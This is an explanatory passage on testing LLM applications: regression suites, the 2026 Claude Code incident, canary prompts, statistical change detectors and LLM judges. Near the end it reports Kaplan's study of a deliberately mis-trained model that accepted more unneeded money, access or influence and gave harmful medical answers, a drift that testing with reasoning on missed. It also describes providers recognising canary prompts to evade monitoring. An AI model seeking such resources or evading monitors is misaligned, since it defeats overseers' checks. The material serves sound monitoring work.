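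The total hardly moved, although the rules made the model much better at one task and much worse at another. The fall from 20 to 17 may be chance, but the fall from 26 to 9 is far too large to be chance. With another model, Llama 3, a fuller rewrite of the prompt raised the total from 39 to 68, while the document score fell from 19 to 16. The tests were simple and mostly built from templates, so the results do not predict what the same rules would do elsewhere.

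Abbassi and colleagues found similar trade-offs between models. On HumanEval+, a set of 164 short algorithm problems, moving from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o reduced wrong programs by about 4 per 100 tasks but increased missing imports or declarations (the lines that load a library or introduce a variable) by about 11 per 100. On 1,140 more practical tasks, wrong programs rose by 12 per 100 and these omissions by 52. A developer who tested only whether the programs solved the algorithm problems would have seen an improvement.

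Chishti and colleagues grouped 25 prompts by risk and ran them on seven Claude models. Login and database access functions stayed stable across models, while tasks that required JSON changed more. Some models returned empty JSON where an earlier one had filled it in, and one wrapped its output in extra data. The results show that a loss can be confined to one risk group, but 25 prompts and partly manual checks are not enough to establish how often that happens.

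Grouping test cases can also reduce the number of runs needed. Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, tested agents that repair software faults. They first ran the whole suite on the old version and sorted the cases into groups. Within each group, the agent worked in a similar way and either mostly succeeded or mostly failed. After a change, they ran only a few cases from each group. They compared the new logs with the old ones, for example in how the agent moved between reading, editing and testing code, and ranked the groups by how likely their results were to have got worse. Testing the groups in this order found the affected ones sooner than testing them in random order. The method relies on the few cases resembling the rest of their group, so it could easily miss a fault that affects one unusual case.

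### How many cases a suite needs

Suppose a new model lowers the assistant's true accuracy from 80 to 77 per cent. Testers often ask for 80 per cent power, which means an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall of this size. They also commonly test at the 5 per cent level, which means a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if accuracy has not changed. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of cases *n*:

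*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × *v* / *d*²

*d* is the size of the fall, 0.03, and *v* is the variance of the difference between the two versions' results. The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. The square of their sum is 7.85.

If each version answers its own random sample of requests, *v* is the sum of the two versions' variances, 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.337. The shop then needs 7.85 × 0.337 / 0.0009, or about 2,900 cases per version.

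If both versions answer the same cases, *v* is roughly the share of cases that only one of them gets right. If 7 per cent of the cases break and 4 per cent are repaired, the net fall is again 3 points, but *v* is 0.11 and about 960 shared cases are enough. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains that cases which both versions get right, or both get wrong, give no information about which version is better. Across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that comparing case by case reduced the number of cases needed by a median factor of 2.15. He also warns that several common calculators, combined with a simple correction for shared cases, give only about half the number needed.

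Kübler and colleagues judge the results with a version of McNemar's 1947 test. They count only the breaks and repairs. If the new version is exactly as accurate as the old one, each changed case is equally likely to be a break or a repair, like a coin toss. If 1,000 cases produce 70 breaks and 40 repairs, a split at least that bad would occur by chance about three times in 1,000. With 200 cases, the same rates give 14 breaks and 8 repairs, and a split at least that bad would occur by chance about one time in seven.

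By Kotawala's formula, the shop's 200 cases would detect this 3-point fall only about one time in four. For an 80 per cent chance of detection, the fall would have to be about 6.6 points. Large benchmarks can detect much smaller falls. Kübler and colleagues used about 20,000 questions to detect a drop of 0.3 points in a model with 70 billion parameters.

They also suggest removing questions whose results are unlikely to change. They ran one benchmark ten times with some added randomness and dropped the questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. This nearly halved the benchmark but kept 86 per cent of the flips that a heavily compressed version of the model had produced. The shorter benchmark is a quick way to detect a fall in accuracy, although it no longer measures the accuracy itself. The shop shouldn't trim its policy cases in this way, because a case that the assistant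 has always passed, such as refusing to reveal an address, is there to catch the first failure.

### The Claude Code incident of 2026

In March and April 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's AI tool for programmers, got worse for many users after changes that had gone through the company's tests. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the models:

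| Change | In effect | Tests and reviews before release | Result for users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Internal tests showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits | The tool seemed less intelligent |
| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by staff | The model became forgetful and repetitive |
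| New instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Several weeks of internal testing, with no regressions in the chosen evaluations | Code quality fell |

Anthropic lowered Claude Code's reasoning effort because long reasoning sometimes made the screen appear frozen. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* states that internal tests caught none of the three problems, but they had shown a small loss of intelligence from this change. Anthropic accepted that loss in return for shorter waits. Users told the company they would rather have the intelligence, and it later called the decision "the wrong tradeoff".

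The second change contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. Anthropic wanted to clear old reasoning once when a user resumed a session after more than an hour's break, to make resuming cheaper. Instead, the software cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block. Tests that start a new session and finish within minutes cannot trigger this bug, however many are run. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most command-line sessions.

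Human reviewers also missed the bug, and Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty changes. Given enough of the surrounding code, the reviewer found the bug with the newer model, Opus 4.7, but not with Opus 4.6.

The instruction to write less limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final answers, unless a task needed more detail. During the investigation, engineers used a broader set of evaluations than before and removed lines from the instructions to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction. A suite of a few hundred cases will usually miss a drop of that size, and so will a much larger suite if the instruction does not affect the tasks in it.

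Users noticed a decline in Claude Code before Anthropic's tests detected it. Anthropic began investigating their reports in early March, but at first could not distinguish them from normal variation in feedback, and neither internal use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. The changes behind the decline affected different users at different times, so the complaints did not fit a single pattern. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some customers cancelled their subscriptions and that the company initially implied nothing was wrong.

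Some users did their own analysis. According to InfoQ, Stella Laurenzo examined 6,852 session files and found that the model had shifted from researching the code first to editing it straight away. Users can be right about a symptom and still have difficulty identifying the cause. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, writing on Hacker News as bcherny, replied to one detailed report that the suspected setting only hid the reasoning and did not reduce it. Anthropic nevertheless says that users' feedback and reproducible examples made it possible to find and fix the faults.

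Anthropic now plans to run a broad suite on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives. This should help catch faults like the one the length limit caused. More test cases of the same kind would not have revealed the caching bug, so it needs other remedies. More of Anthropic's staff will use exactly the same version as the public, and its code reviewer will see more of the surrounding code. Changes that might make the model less capable will go out gradually, after a trial period.

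### Cases outside the suite

If the shop drew its cases at random from live requests, it could use the results to estimate how well the assistant handles other requests from the same period. The sample-size calculations above assume such a sample. Regression suites are seldom random samples, because engineers pick past failures and policy cases. An assistant that scores 95 per cent on such a suite may therefore get more or less than 95 per cent of live requests right.

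Passing a test suite is even weaker evidence of how a system will handle new questions when the system has been tuned to pass it. Tursio's engineers rewrote their prompts until every test passed, so the final 100 per cent shows that they fixed the known failures but gives little indication of how the system will handle unfamiliar questions. The same problem arises when a model has trained on the test cases. Tripathi and colleagues themselves write that regression tests protect only the current workload and cannot guarantee that an application is ready for a newer model.

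A stored case supports a conclusion about a new request only if the assistant treats the two alike. Metamorphic tests can check this for particular kinds of difference. If the shop rewords all 200 requests and changes the names and prices, and the results are still as expected, it has some evidence about many similar requests. But if no case involves gift cards, it has no evidence about a request involving a kettle bought with one. Similarly, tests in new sessions gave Anthropic no evidence about sessions that had been idle for an hour.

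Engineers can measure how much of an ordinary program's code their tests run. Chishti and colleagues note that language-model systems have no comparable measure, because requests come in natural language and many expectations are unwritten. Engineers therefore cannot tell from a passed suite how many kinds of request remain untested.

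## Canary prompts and detecting that a model has changed

A provider can replace the model behind the refund assistant many hours before the next nightly run of the regression suite. The shop can notice the change sooner by using canary prompts, which are fixed prompts that software sends to a live system on a schedule. The software then compares the answers with a baseline. Nobody needs to know the right answers, because the comparison only tests whether the answers have changed.

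*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is an early demonstration that changes between model versions can be large. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same questions. On 1,000 questions about whether a number is prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent. Half the numbers were prime, and the June GPT-4 called almost every number composite, so it scored about as well as a program that always answers "no". It had also stopped reasoning step by step, although the prompt asked for it, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to four. GPT-4 improved on questions that required combining several facts. OpenAI offered the two versions under separate dates, so the study measured how much known versions can differ and did not detect an unannounced change.

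Repeating whole benchmarks to catch silent changes is expensive. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, a project called DailyBench tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Researchers have therefore looked for cheaper tests that need only a few short answers.

### Model equality testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats detecting a changed model as a standard statistical problem. Let *P*(*y*|*x*) be the probability that a reference model gives the answer *y* to the prompt *x*, and let *Q*(*y*|*x*) be the corresponding probability for the endpoint under test. The tester checks whether *P* and *Q* are equal on the chosen prompts. The reference can be the tester's own copy of the model or the same endpoint at an earlier date.

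Their test collects about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from both sources and compares the answers in pairs. For each pair, it counts the positions at which both answers have the same token. It then calculates:

average matches within the reference answers + average matches within the endpoint's answers − 2 × average matches between the two groups

If both groups come from the same distribution, the result should be close to zero. In simulations, the test detected models that had been compressed or given a hidden watermark with a median power of 77.4 per cent. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues used it on 31 commercial endpoints serving Meta's Llama models, at less than $1 per test. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's released weights, and some differed more than a completely different model would have.

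The test can miss differences that its measure ignores. If a tester records only whether each answer is right, two models with the same accuracy look the same even if one is polite and the other abusive. Counting matching tokens detects many more differences, but Gao and colleagues note that it can also find zero difference between two different distributions.

### Log probability tracking

Some providers return the model's log probabilities as well as its text. These are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the likeliest tokens, and they reveal small shifts that would rarely alter the text itself. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* uses them in a test that works as follows:

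1. Send the prompt "x" several times and ask for one token of output, together with the log probabilities of the top candidates. Do the same again later.
2. For each candidate token *i*, average its log probability over the earlier answers (*a*ᵢ) and over the later ones (*b*ᵢ). If a token is missing from one answer's list, use the lowest value on that list.
3. Calculate the average shift over all *n* tokens, *S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|.
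4. Pool all the answers, shuffle them into two new groups of the same size, and calculate *S* again. Repeat this many times. The share of shuffles that give an *S* at least as large as the real one is the p-value.

Suppose three tokens had average log probabilities of −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 last week and have −0.6, −1.1 and −3.4 today. The shifts are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, so their mean, *S*, is 0.2. Log probabilities vary a little between identical requests, and the shuffling tests whether that variation alone could plausibly produce an *S* of 0.2. If 1 per cent of shuffles give an *S* of at least 0.2, the p-value is 0.01.

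To measure the accuracy of such tests, the same paper introduced TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 altered versions of a model. Some versions get between one and 512 steps of extra training, and others have weights removed or random noise added. The table gives results for 290 versions of five small models. AUC is the chance that a test gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5. The costs are for hourly tests at GPT-4.1 prices.

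| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The margins of error for the first two methods overlap, so the clearest advantage of log probability tracking is its lower price. It was also far better at detecting small changes, including a single step of ordinary training. All three methods performed poorly at detecting changes made with LoRA, a common form of training that alters the model less because it adjusts only a small set of added weights.

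The researchers then checked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. Their alarm rule was much stricter than in the laboratory. It compared the last 24 answers with the 24 before them and required *S* to exceed 1.0, meaning that token probabilities had shifted by a typical factor of about 2.7. *S* also had to be at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. The rule would have missed most of the subtle changes in TinyChange, and it could also miss a gradual change because it compares each day only with the day before.

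Nobody has confirmed the 37 changes. The researchers asked providers about earlier suspected changes, but two declined to give details and two did not answer. The method also depends on the provider's cooperation. Only 23 per cent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests sent through that gateway, which blocked the one-token test there.

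### Border input tracking

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only the text of the answers. It uses border inputs, prompts for which two tokens are tied, or nearly tied, as the most likely first token of the answer.

Near-ties become extremely sensitive at low temperature. If the two leading tokens have scores that differ by *g*, the model picks the first with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*g*/*T*)), where *T* is the temperature. Suppose an update raises *g* by 0.01. The table shows the probability of the first token before and after the update:

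| Temperature | Tied prompt (*g* from 0 to 0.01) | Ordinary prompt (*g* from 2 to 2.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% to 50.25% | 88.1% to 88.2% |
| 0.01 | 50% to 73.1% | 100% to 100% |
| 0.001 | 50% to 99.995% | 100% to 100% |

At temperature 1, a tester would need hundreds of thousands of answers to detect either change reliably. At temperature 0.001, the tied prompt goes from two alternating answers to a single one, which the tester can detect with a handful of requests. Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this. With two tokens, the ratio of signal to sampling noise depends on *p*(1 − *p*)(*d*/*T*)², where *p* is the first token's probability and *d* is the change in *g*. As *T* approaches zero, the signal grows without limit for a tied prompt, because *p*(1 − *p*) stays at a quarter, but disappears for any other prompt, because *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks exponentially.

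Chauvin and colleagues found many exact ties between a model's most likely answers, though such ties ought to be very rare. They attribute this to rounding and to small variations between identical requests. Their procedure sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer, called border inputs. It samples each border input 50 times as a baseline. Each later check sends five border inputs three times each and compares how often each answer appears with the baseline.

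On an enlarged version of TinyChange, the border-input method reached an AUC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The next-best text-only method reached 0.61 at that price. Chauvin and colleagues searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints and found at least one on 73 to 78 per cent of them, depending on how many prompts they tried and whether they paid for reasoning tokens.

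They monitored a smaller group of 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matches an entry in the public changelog of Together AI, a provider that had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a newer, larger one. The other seven have no such direct confirmation, though the changelog may help explain two of them.

Fifteen answers from one day are weak evidence. If two tokens are equally likely, three draws give the same token a quarter of the time, so a prompt can look as if its tie has broken when the model hasn't changed. This happens to all five prompts at once in only about one in 1,000 checks. Chauvin and colleagues also counted a change only if the answers stayed close to the baseline for at least four days and then stayed away from it for at least four. This rule filters out brief flukes, but it also misses a real fault that lasts three days. After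 a real change, the tester has to search for border inputs again, because the new model has different ties.

### Stability Monitor

Stability Monitor, the system with four parts described at the start, avoids that search by using the same prompts for every model. In return, each round takes 800 requests instead of 15. It converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar answers lie close together. For each prompt, it calculates the energy distance between the old and new answers:

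2 × average distance between old and new − average distance among the old − average distance among the new

It sums these distances over all prompts and computes a p-value by shuffling, as in log probability tracking. It then combines the p-values from successive rounds. Whenever it records a change, it makes the latest round its new baseline.

Leshin and colleagues tested the system on models they hosted themselves. It took a round of samples every hour while they changed one thing at a time. It detected a switch from Qwen to Llama, to a newer model version, to different serving software and to a compressed copy of the model in the next round. It took 18 rounds to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, because the same model's answers became only slightly less varied and each round added little evidence.

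They also monitored several providers of the open model Kimi-K2. In November 2025, the system reported a change in nearly every round on DeepInfra's endpoint, but none on the endpoint of Moonshot, the model's developer. When the system reported a change at Parasail in December, the company confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed.

### False alarms under repeated testing

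An hourly test at the 5 per cent level runs 8,760 times a year on each endpoint and gives about 438 false alarms if nothing changes.

Testing the same data repeatedly as it accumulates causes a similar problem. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulated checking an ordinary p-value 100 times as data came in and stopping once it fell below 0.05. In 37.6 per cent of the simulated studies, this procedure found an effect that did not exist. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested a monitor that checks whether a grading model's scores still agree with human labels. A common statistical test at the 5 per cent level, repeated over a moving window as each score arrived, raised a false alarm in 75 per cent of unchanged streams on one dataset and 67 per cent on another. Each stream contained only about 240 scores.

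The shop could divide the 5 per cent by 8,760 and raise an alarm only when a p-value is below about 0.000006. That keeps the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5 per cent. But a small change, such as the one in temperature, may never produce a p-value that low in a single round, however long the change lasts.

Sequential tests solve this by accumulating weak evidence. They use e-values, which *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) defines as nonnegative numbers whose expected value, given everything seen so far, is at most 1 if nothing has changed. The monitor multiplies the e-values from successive rounds. Ville's inequality guarantees that, if nothing has changed, the product has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the monitor runs. The product is like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and keeps betting all of it in fair games. The gambler will seldom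 reach $20, and checking the total more often does not make that more likely.

One simple way to turn a p-value into an e-value is *e* = 1/(2√*p*). A p-value of 0.04 gives 2.5, and one of 0.5 gives about 0.71. After a single chance result of 0.04, the product rises from 1 to 2.5, and a few ordinary rounds bring it back down. If a change produces 0.04 in every round, the product reaches 39 in the fourth, passing the threshold of 20 and triggering the alarm. A change that multiplies the product by 1.18 per round takes about 18 rounds to reach the threshold. In Li's experiment, a monitor of this type raised false alarms in only 3 per cent of unchanged streams.

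This simple version becomes slow after a long quiet period. With the formula above, a day of hourly rounds without a change typically shrinks the product to about a hundredth, and a month shrinks it to practically nothing. A real change would then have to make up all the lost ground. The CUSUM method, which dates from 1954, avoids this by never starting a round from less than 1:

new total = *e* × max(previous total, 1)

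A monitor that keeps returning to 1 will eventually raise a false alarm, so this method limits how often false alarms happen rather than the chance of ever raising one. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, prove that an alarm threshold of 1/*α* makes the average time to a false alarm at least 1/*α* rounds. If the shop accepts one false alarm a year, it sets the threshold at 8,760. A change that gives a p-value of 0.04 every hour then triggers the alarm after ten hours. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that methods that limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm often take longer to detect a change.

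These guarantees depend on what "nothing has changed" means. Many such monitors require exchangeable data, meaning that the order of the observations carries no information. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, ran one on five real forecasting datasets, including electricity use and traffic. It raised an alarm in at most one of 60 runs on artificial exchangeable data, but in all 135 runs on the real data, where the textbook guarantee would allow about seven. Some of the real data may have contained actual drift, but the full system, in which the monitor adjusted the forecasting program it was watching, also raised alarms in all 60 runs on artificial data without drift. A canary monitor makes no such adjustments, but its data can still fail to be exchangeable if the provider's load follows a daily rhythm and answers at noon differ systematically from answers at midnight.

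Reusing one baseline can cause false alarms. If the baseline answers happen to be unusual, every later round looks slightly different from them, and multiplying the e-values counts the same accident as new evidence each time. A larger baseline reduces this risk. Before relying on the monitor, the shop can also run it on a model it knows to be unchanged and count the false alarms.

### What an alarm establishes

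Even a correct alarm does not show whether a change is harmful. One of the 37 changes in the log probability study was probably a superficial adjustment to how the endpoint splits text into tokens, because the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same. Parasail's new hardware may have made no difference that a customer would notice. Repairing a security weakness can trigger the same alarm as introducing one.

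A canary prompt can detect a change without identifying its cause. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, tested whether companies that resell access to models deliver the model they advertise. The researchers repeatedly asked for a choice from a short list, such as letters or colours, and compared how often each option came up. With 250 requests, costing between $0.003 and $0.048 in total, the test was right more than 99.5 per cent of the time for each of the four models they examined in detail. But changes in settings could trigger an alarm even when the model was the same. The researchers could not tell from the answers alone whether they were getting a different model or the same model with an added search tool or hidden instructions.

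An alarm is therefore most useful as a reason to run checks that take more effort. When one goes off, the shop can immediately rerun its 200 stored cases and have an employee read some recent refusals. It could also choose canaries closer to the assistant's work. *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools an AI agent selects, and a shift from "look up the order" to "issue a refund" would be more informative than a shift in the favourite colour.

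### Why an unchanged model may be unsafe

A comparison with the baseline cannot show whether the baseline behaviour was itself safe, so that needs separate evidence. A result of "no change" also does not rule out changes too small for the test to detect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) calculates this limit for a test of safety-related behaviour. With 35 harmful requests, the smallest change the test could reliably detect was 11 to 23 percentage points, depending on the model and its settings. If a model's rate of complying with harmful requests rose from 13 to 20 per cent, the test would usually report no significant change. Halving the smallest detectable change requires four times as many requests. Kaplan recommends reporting how large a change could have gone undetected, which is more informative than reporting only that the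 test found no change.

The result can also depend on a setting that the test holds fixed. Kaplan trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 6,000 medical questions. In one version, 75 per cent of the training answers were subtly harmful, and in another all were correct. He then tested the models with step-by-step reasoning on and off. One set of questions checked whether the model declines money, access or influence that its task does not require.

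| | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the share of such offers declined, compared with the correctly trained version | 1.2 points | 30.4 points |
| Harmful answers to new medical questions | 2% | 42% |

With reasoning on, the 1.2-point difference was within the noise, so the test would have passed the harmful version as unchanged. A more sensitive method, such as log probability tracking, might have detected the change in weights, but not that the model had become more dangerous.

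Both columns describe the same weights. An operator who turns reasoning off to save money could expose the harmful behaviour even if the provider changes nothing. A canary that always runs with reasoning on would still match its baseline, so testing with both settings is an easy precaution. Kaplan's result comes from one small reasoning model that he deliberately trained on bad advice, and the effect may be larger or smaller in other models.

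### Changes that a fixed prompt misses

The methods above work because most changes to a model's weights shift its answers to almost any prompt. After Gao and colleagues trained a model on computer code, they could detect the difference in how it continued Wikipedia articles. A change to the surrounding software may affect behaviour only under certain conditions. For example, the Claude Code caching bug arose only in sessions that users resumed after a long break, so a canary that opens a new session each time would never have triggered it. Similarly, a canary prompt consisting of the letter "x" cannot trigger a fault that affects only long conversations or messages with photos.

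Some changes affect only part of the traffic. Chauvin and colleagues mention faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that went unnoticed for weeks, although they affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. If a provider sends a share *s* of requests to a different model, the average difference in the answers is only *s* times as large, and a test typically needs about 1/*s*² times as many answers to detect it, or about 39 times as many for a share of 16 per cent. If the provider redirects requests according to their length or the customer's price plan, the canary prompts may never be redirected.

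A dishonest provider can also recognise the canary, because an hourly request consisting of "x" is easy to spot. The provider could then send it to the advertised model while giving customers a cheaper one. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that a reseller could do this to their prompts. Varying the prompts and making them resemble customers' messages makes them harder to recognise, but the shop then needs a baseline for each new prompt.

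Finally, the change may be outside the endpoint. The refund assistant also depends on its instructions, the refund policy, the order database and the payment service. If an employee uploads last year's policy by mistake, the response to a canary sent straight to the model will still match its baseline, while customers get wrong decisions. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* mentions three incidents in 2025 in which the version of Grok on the social network X ran with altered instructions. Two were blamed on rogue employees and one on a faulty update. A canary sent to the Grok model through its developer interface would probably have missed these changes, because the instructions belonged to the version on X.

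The shop can cover more of this software by sending canary prompts through the whole assistant, with a dummy customer and a dummy order. The monitor will then also flag every deliberate edit to the instructions or the policy, so the shop has to record a new baseline after each release. If it does this automatically, any fault introduced by the release becomes part of the baseline, and later checks won't flag it.

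## Using language models to grade meaning

The shop cannot use stored cases and canary prompts to check whether the replies it sent to real customers yesterday were true, fair and safe, because nobody has stored correct answers to those requests. An employee could read and judge the replies, but at two minutes each, 100,000 replies a month would take more than 3,300 hours.

Many companies use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output against written criteria. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes judges as cheaper and faster than human graders. Alloula, Licini and colleagues write in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) that large-scale safety evaluation depends almost entirely on LLM judges, because safety questions seldom have a single right answer that software could look up.

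### Setting up a judge

The shop first writes specific criteria. Two readers would usually agree on whether a reply meets the criterion "The reply does not tell the customer to keep using an appliance that is cracked, smokes or has given a shock." A vaguer criterion, such as "The reply is safe", leaves most of the decision to the judge.

The shop then puts these criteria in the judge's prompt with the conversation, the order record and the refund policy, and asks for a verdict and a short reason. Without the order record, the judge cannot detect a wrong amount. If the judge gives scores from 1 to 5, the shop also needs a threshold, such as "flag anything below 4". A higher threshold catches more failures but also flags more acceptable replies.

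Finally, the shop validates the judge against human labels. Suppose employees read 1,000 replies without seeing the judge's verdicts and find 50 failures. The judge flags 40 of them, so its sensitivity is 80 per cent. It passes 931 of the 950 acceptable replies, so its specificity is 98 per cent. Because failures are rare, the shop will probably have to take most of the 50 from past complaints. Those may be easier to spot than failures that no customer noticed, in which case the true sensitivity is below 80 per cent.

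Language model judges have known biases. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* reports that a judge comparing two replies may favour one because of its position, and that judges tend to favour text they generated themselves. Grading each reply in its own prompt avoids the position bias. A judge from a different model family may reduce the self-preference, although later work linked this preference partly to how familiar the text is to the judge.

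### Where judges agree with people

Language models grade well against narrow, explicit criteria. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a small open model judged whether answers satisfied 664 specific grading items and agreed with human annotators on 89.3 per cent of them. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.76. In *LexRubric* (2026), which used open-ended legal tasks, a model judge agreed with legal experts on 79.4 per cent of items, with a kappa of 0.59.

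Strong models can match experts on broader questions too. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas for qualities such as novelty and importance. The experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57 on average, and GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with theirs at 0.59. Weaker models agreed less with the experts. Soundness was the hardest quality to agree on, both for the experts and for every model.

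How closely language-model judges agree with people depends on the criterion. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), the same five judges and three human raters graded the same answers on different criteria. For task quality, agreement between the judges and the people was 88 per cent as high as agreement among the people. For two subjective criteria, it was only 58 and 66 per cent as high.

A gap in the criteria can also go unnoticed. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared how 26 language-model judges and three trained examiners graded the same 15 essay answers from the Thai bar exam. All 29 agreed well where the exam rules prescribed how to grade. Where the rules didn't specify how to grade the reasoning, the examiners split between two defensible readings, and nearly all the judges followed the majority's reading. If the shop picks the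 judge that agrees most with its staff, it may adopt the majority's reading of an unclear refund policy without deciding that this reading is right.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

A judge that looks accurate in validation can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is a real failure, and the judge has the sensitivity of 80 per cent and specificity of 98 per cent found above. Out of 100,000 replies, we would expect:

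| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Acceptable replies | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| All replies | 2,078 | 97,922 | 100,000 |

The judge flags about 2.1 per cent of replies, and under 4 per cent of its flags are correct. If one reply in ten were a failure, as might happen in a test set built from complaints, about 82 per cent of its flags would be correct.

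Better sensitivity would hardly help. A judge that caught all 100 failures would still raise 1,998 false alarms, so fewer than 5 per cent of its flags would be real failures. Raising specificity to 99.9 per cent, with sensitivity unchanged, would cut the false alarms to about 100, and 44 per cent of the flags would be real failures.

The flags are useful even though only about 4 per cent of the flagged replies are failures. Employees find 80 of the 100 failures by reading 2,078 replies instead of 100,000. But the shop should not treat every flagged reply as a failure, for example by automatically reversing the refund.

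The table also shows why overall accuracy is a poor way to choose a judge. The judge in the table is right about 98 per cent of the time, but a program that passes every reply is right 99.9 per cent of the time.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the shop reported the flagged rate as its failure rate, it would overstate the problem about twentyfold. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests. It starts from an equation that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also uses. If *θ* is the true failure rate, then:

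flagged rate = sensitivity × *θ* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *θ*)

The first term counts real failures that the judge flags, and the second counts false alarms. Solving for *θ* gives:

*θ* = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the shop, this gives (0.02078 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.00078 / 0.78 = 0.001, the true rate of one in 1,000.

The raw rate at which a judge accepts answers can overstate or understate a model's accuracy. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge that accepts 30 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 10 per cent of right ones. Its raw rate is too high for any model with a true accuracy below 75 per cent and too low for any model above that, so a weak model and a strong one look more alike than they are.

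The correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to only slightly more than 1. At exactly 1, the judge flags good and bad replies at the same rate, so its verdicts contain no information and the formula divides by zero.

Rare failures are hard to measure even with a good judge, because the estimate depends on a tiny difference between the flagged rate and the false-alarm rate. If the shop believes that specificity is 98 per cent but it is actually 97.5, the formula gives a failure rate of 0.74 per cent, more than seven times the true rate. If specificity is actually 98.5 per cent, the formula gives a negative rate. With 1,000 labelled acceptable replies, the margin of error for specificity is about 0.9 percentage points, so the shop could not tell 97.5 from 98.5.

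The shop would need human labels for about half a million acceptable replies to estimate a failure rate of 0.1 per cent to within 0.05 percentage points, no matter how many replies the judge grades. It could get the same precision without a judge by having people read about 15,000 random replies. The correction therefore suits common problems, such as unclear explanations, better than rare dangerous ones.

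### Borrowed error rates

Measuring the judge's error rates once and reusing them for every new version of the assistant saves money on labels. Lee and colleagues prove that this works even if the new version fails more or less often, as long as the judge's chance of error depends only on whether the answer is right. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows what can happen when that chance also depends on which model wrote the answer.

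Fiedler compared the accuracy of two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. For one judge, Mistral Large, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. These are the resulting estimates of Gemma's lead, in percentage points:

| Method | Gemma's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
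| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
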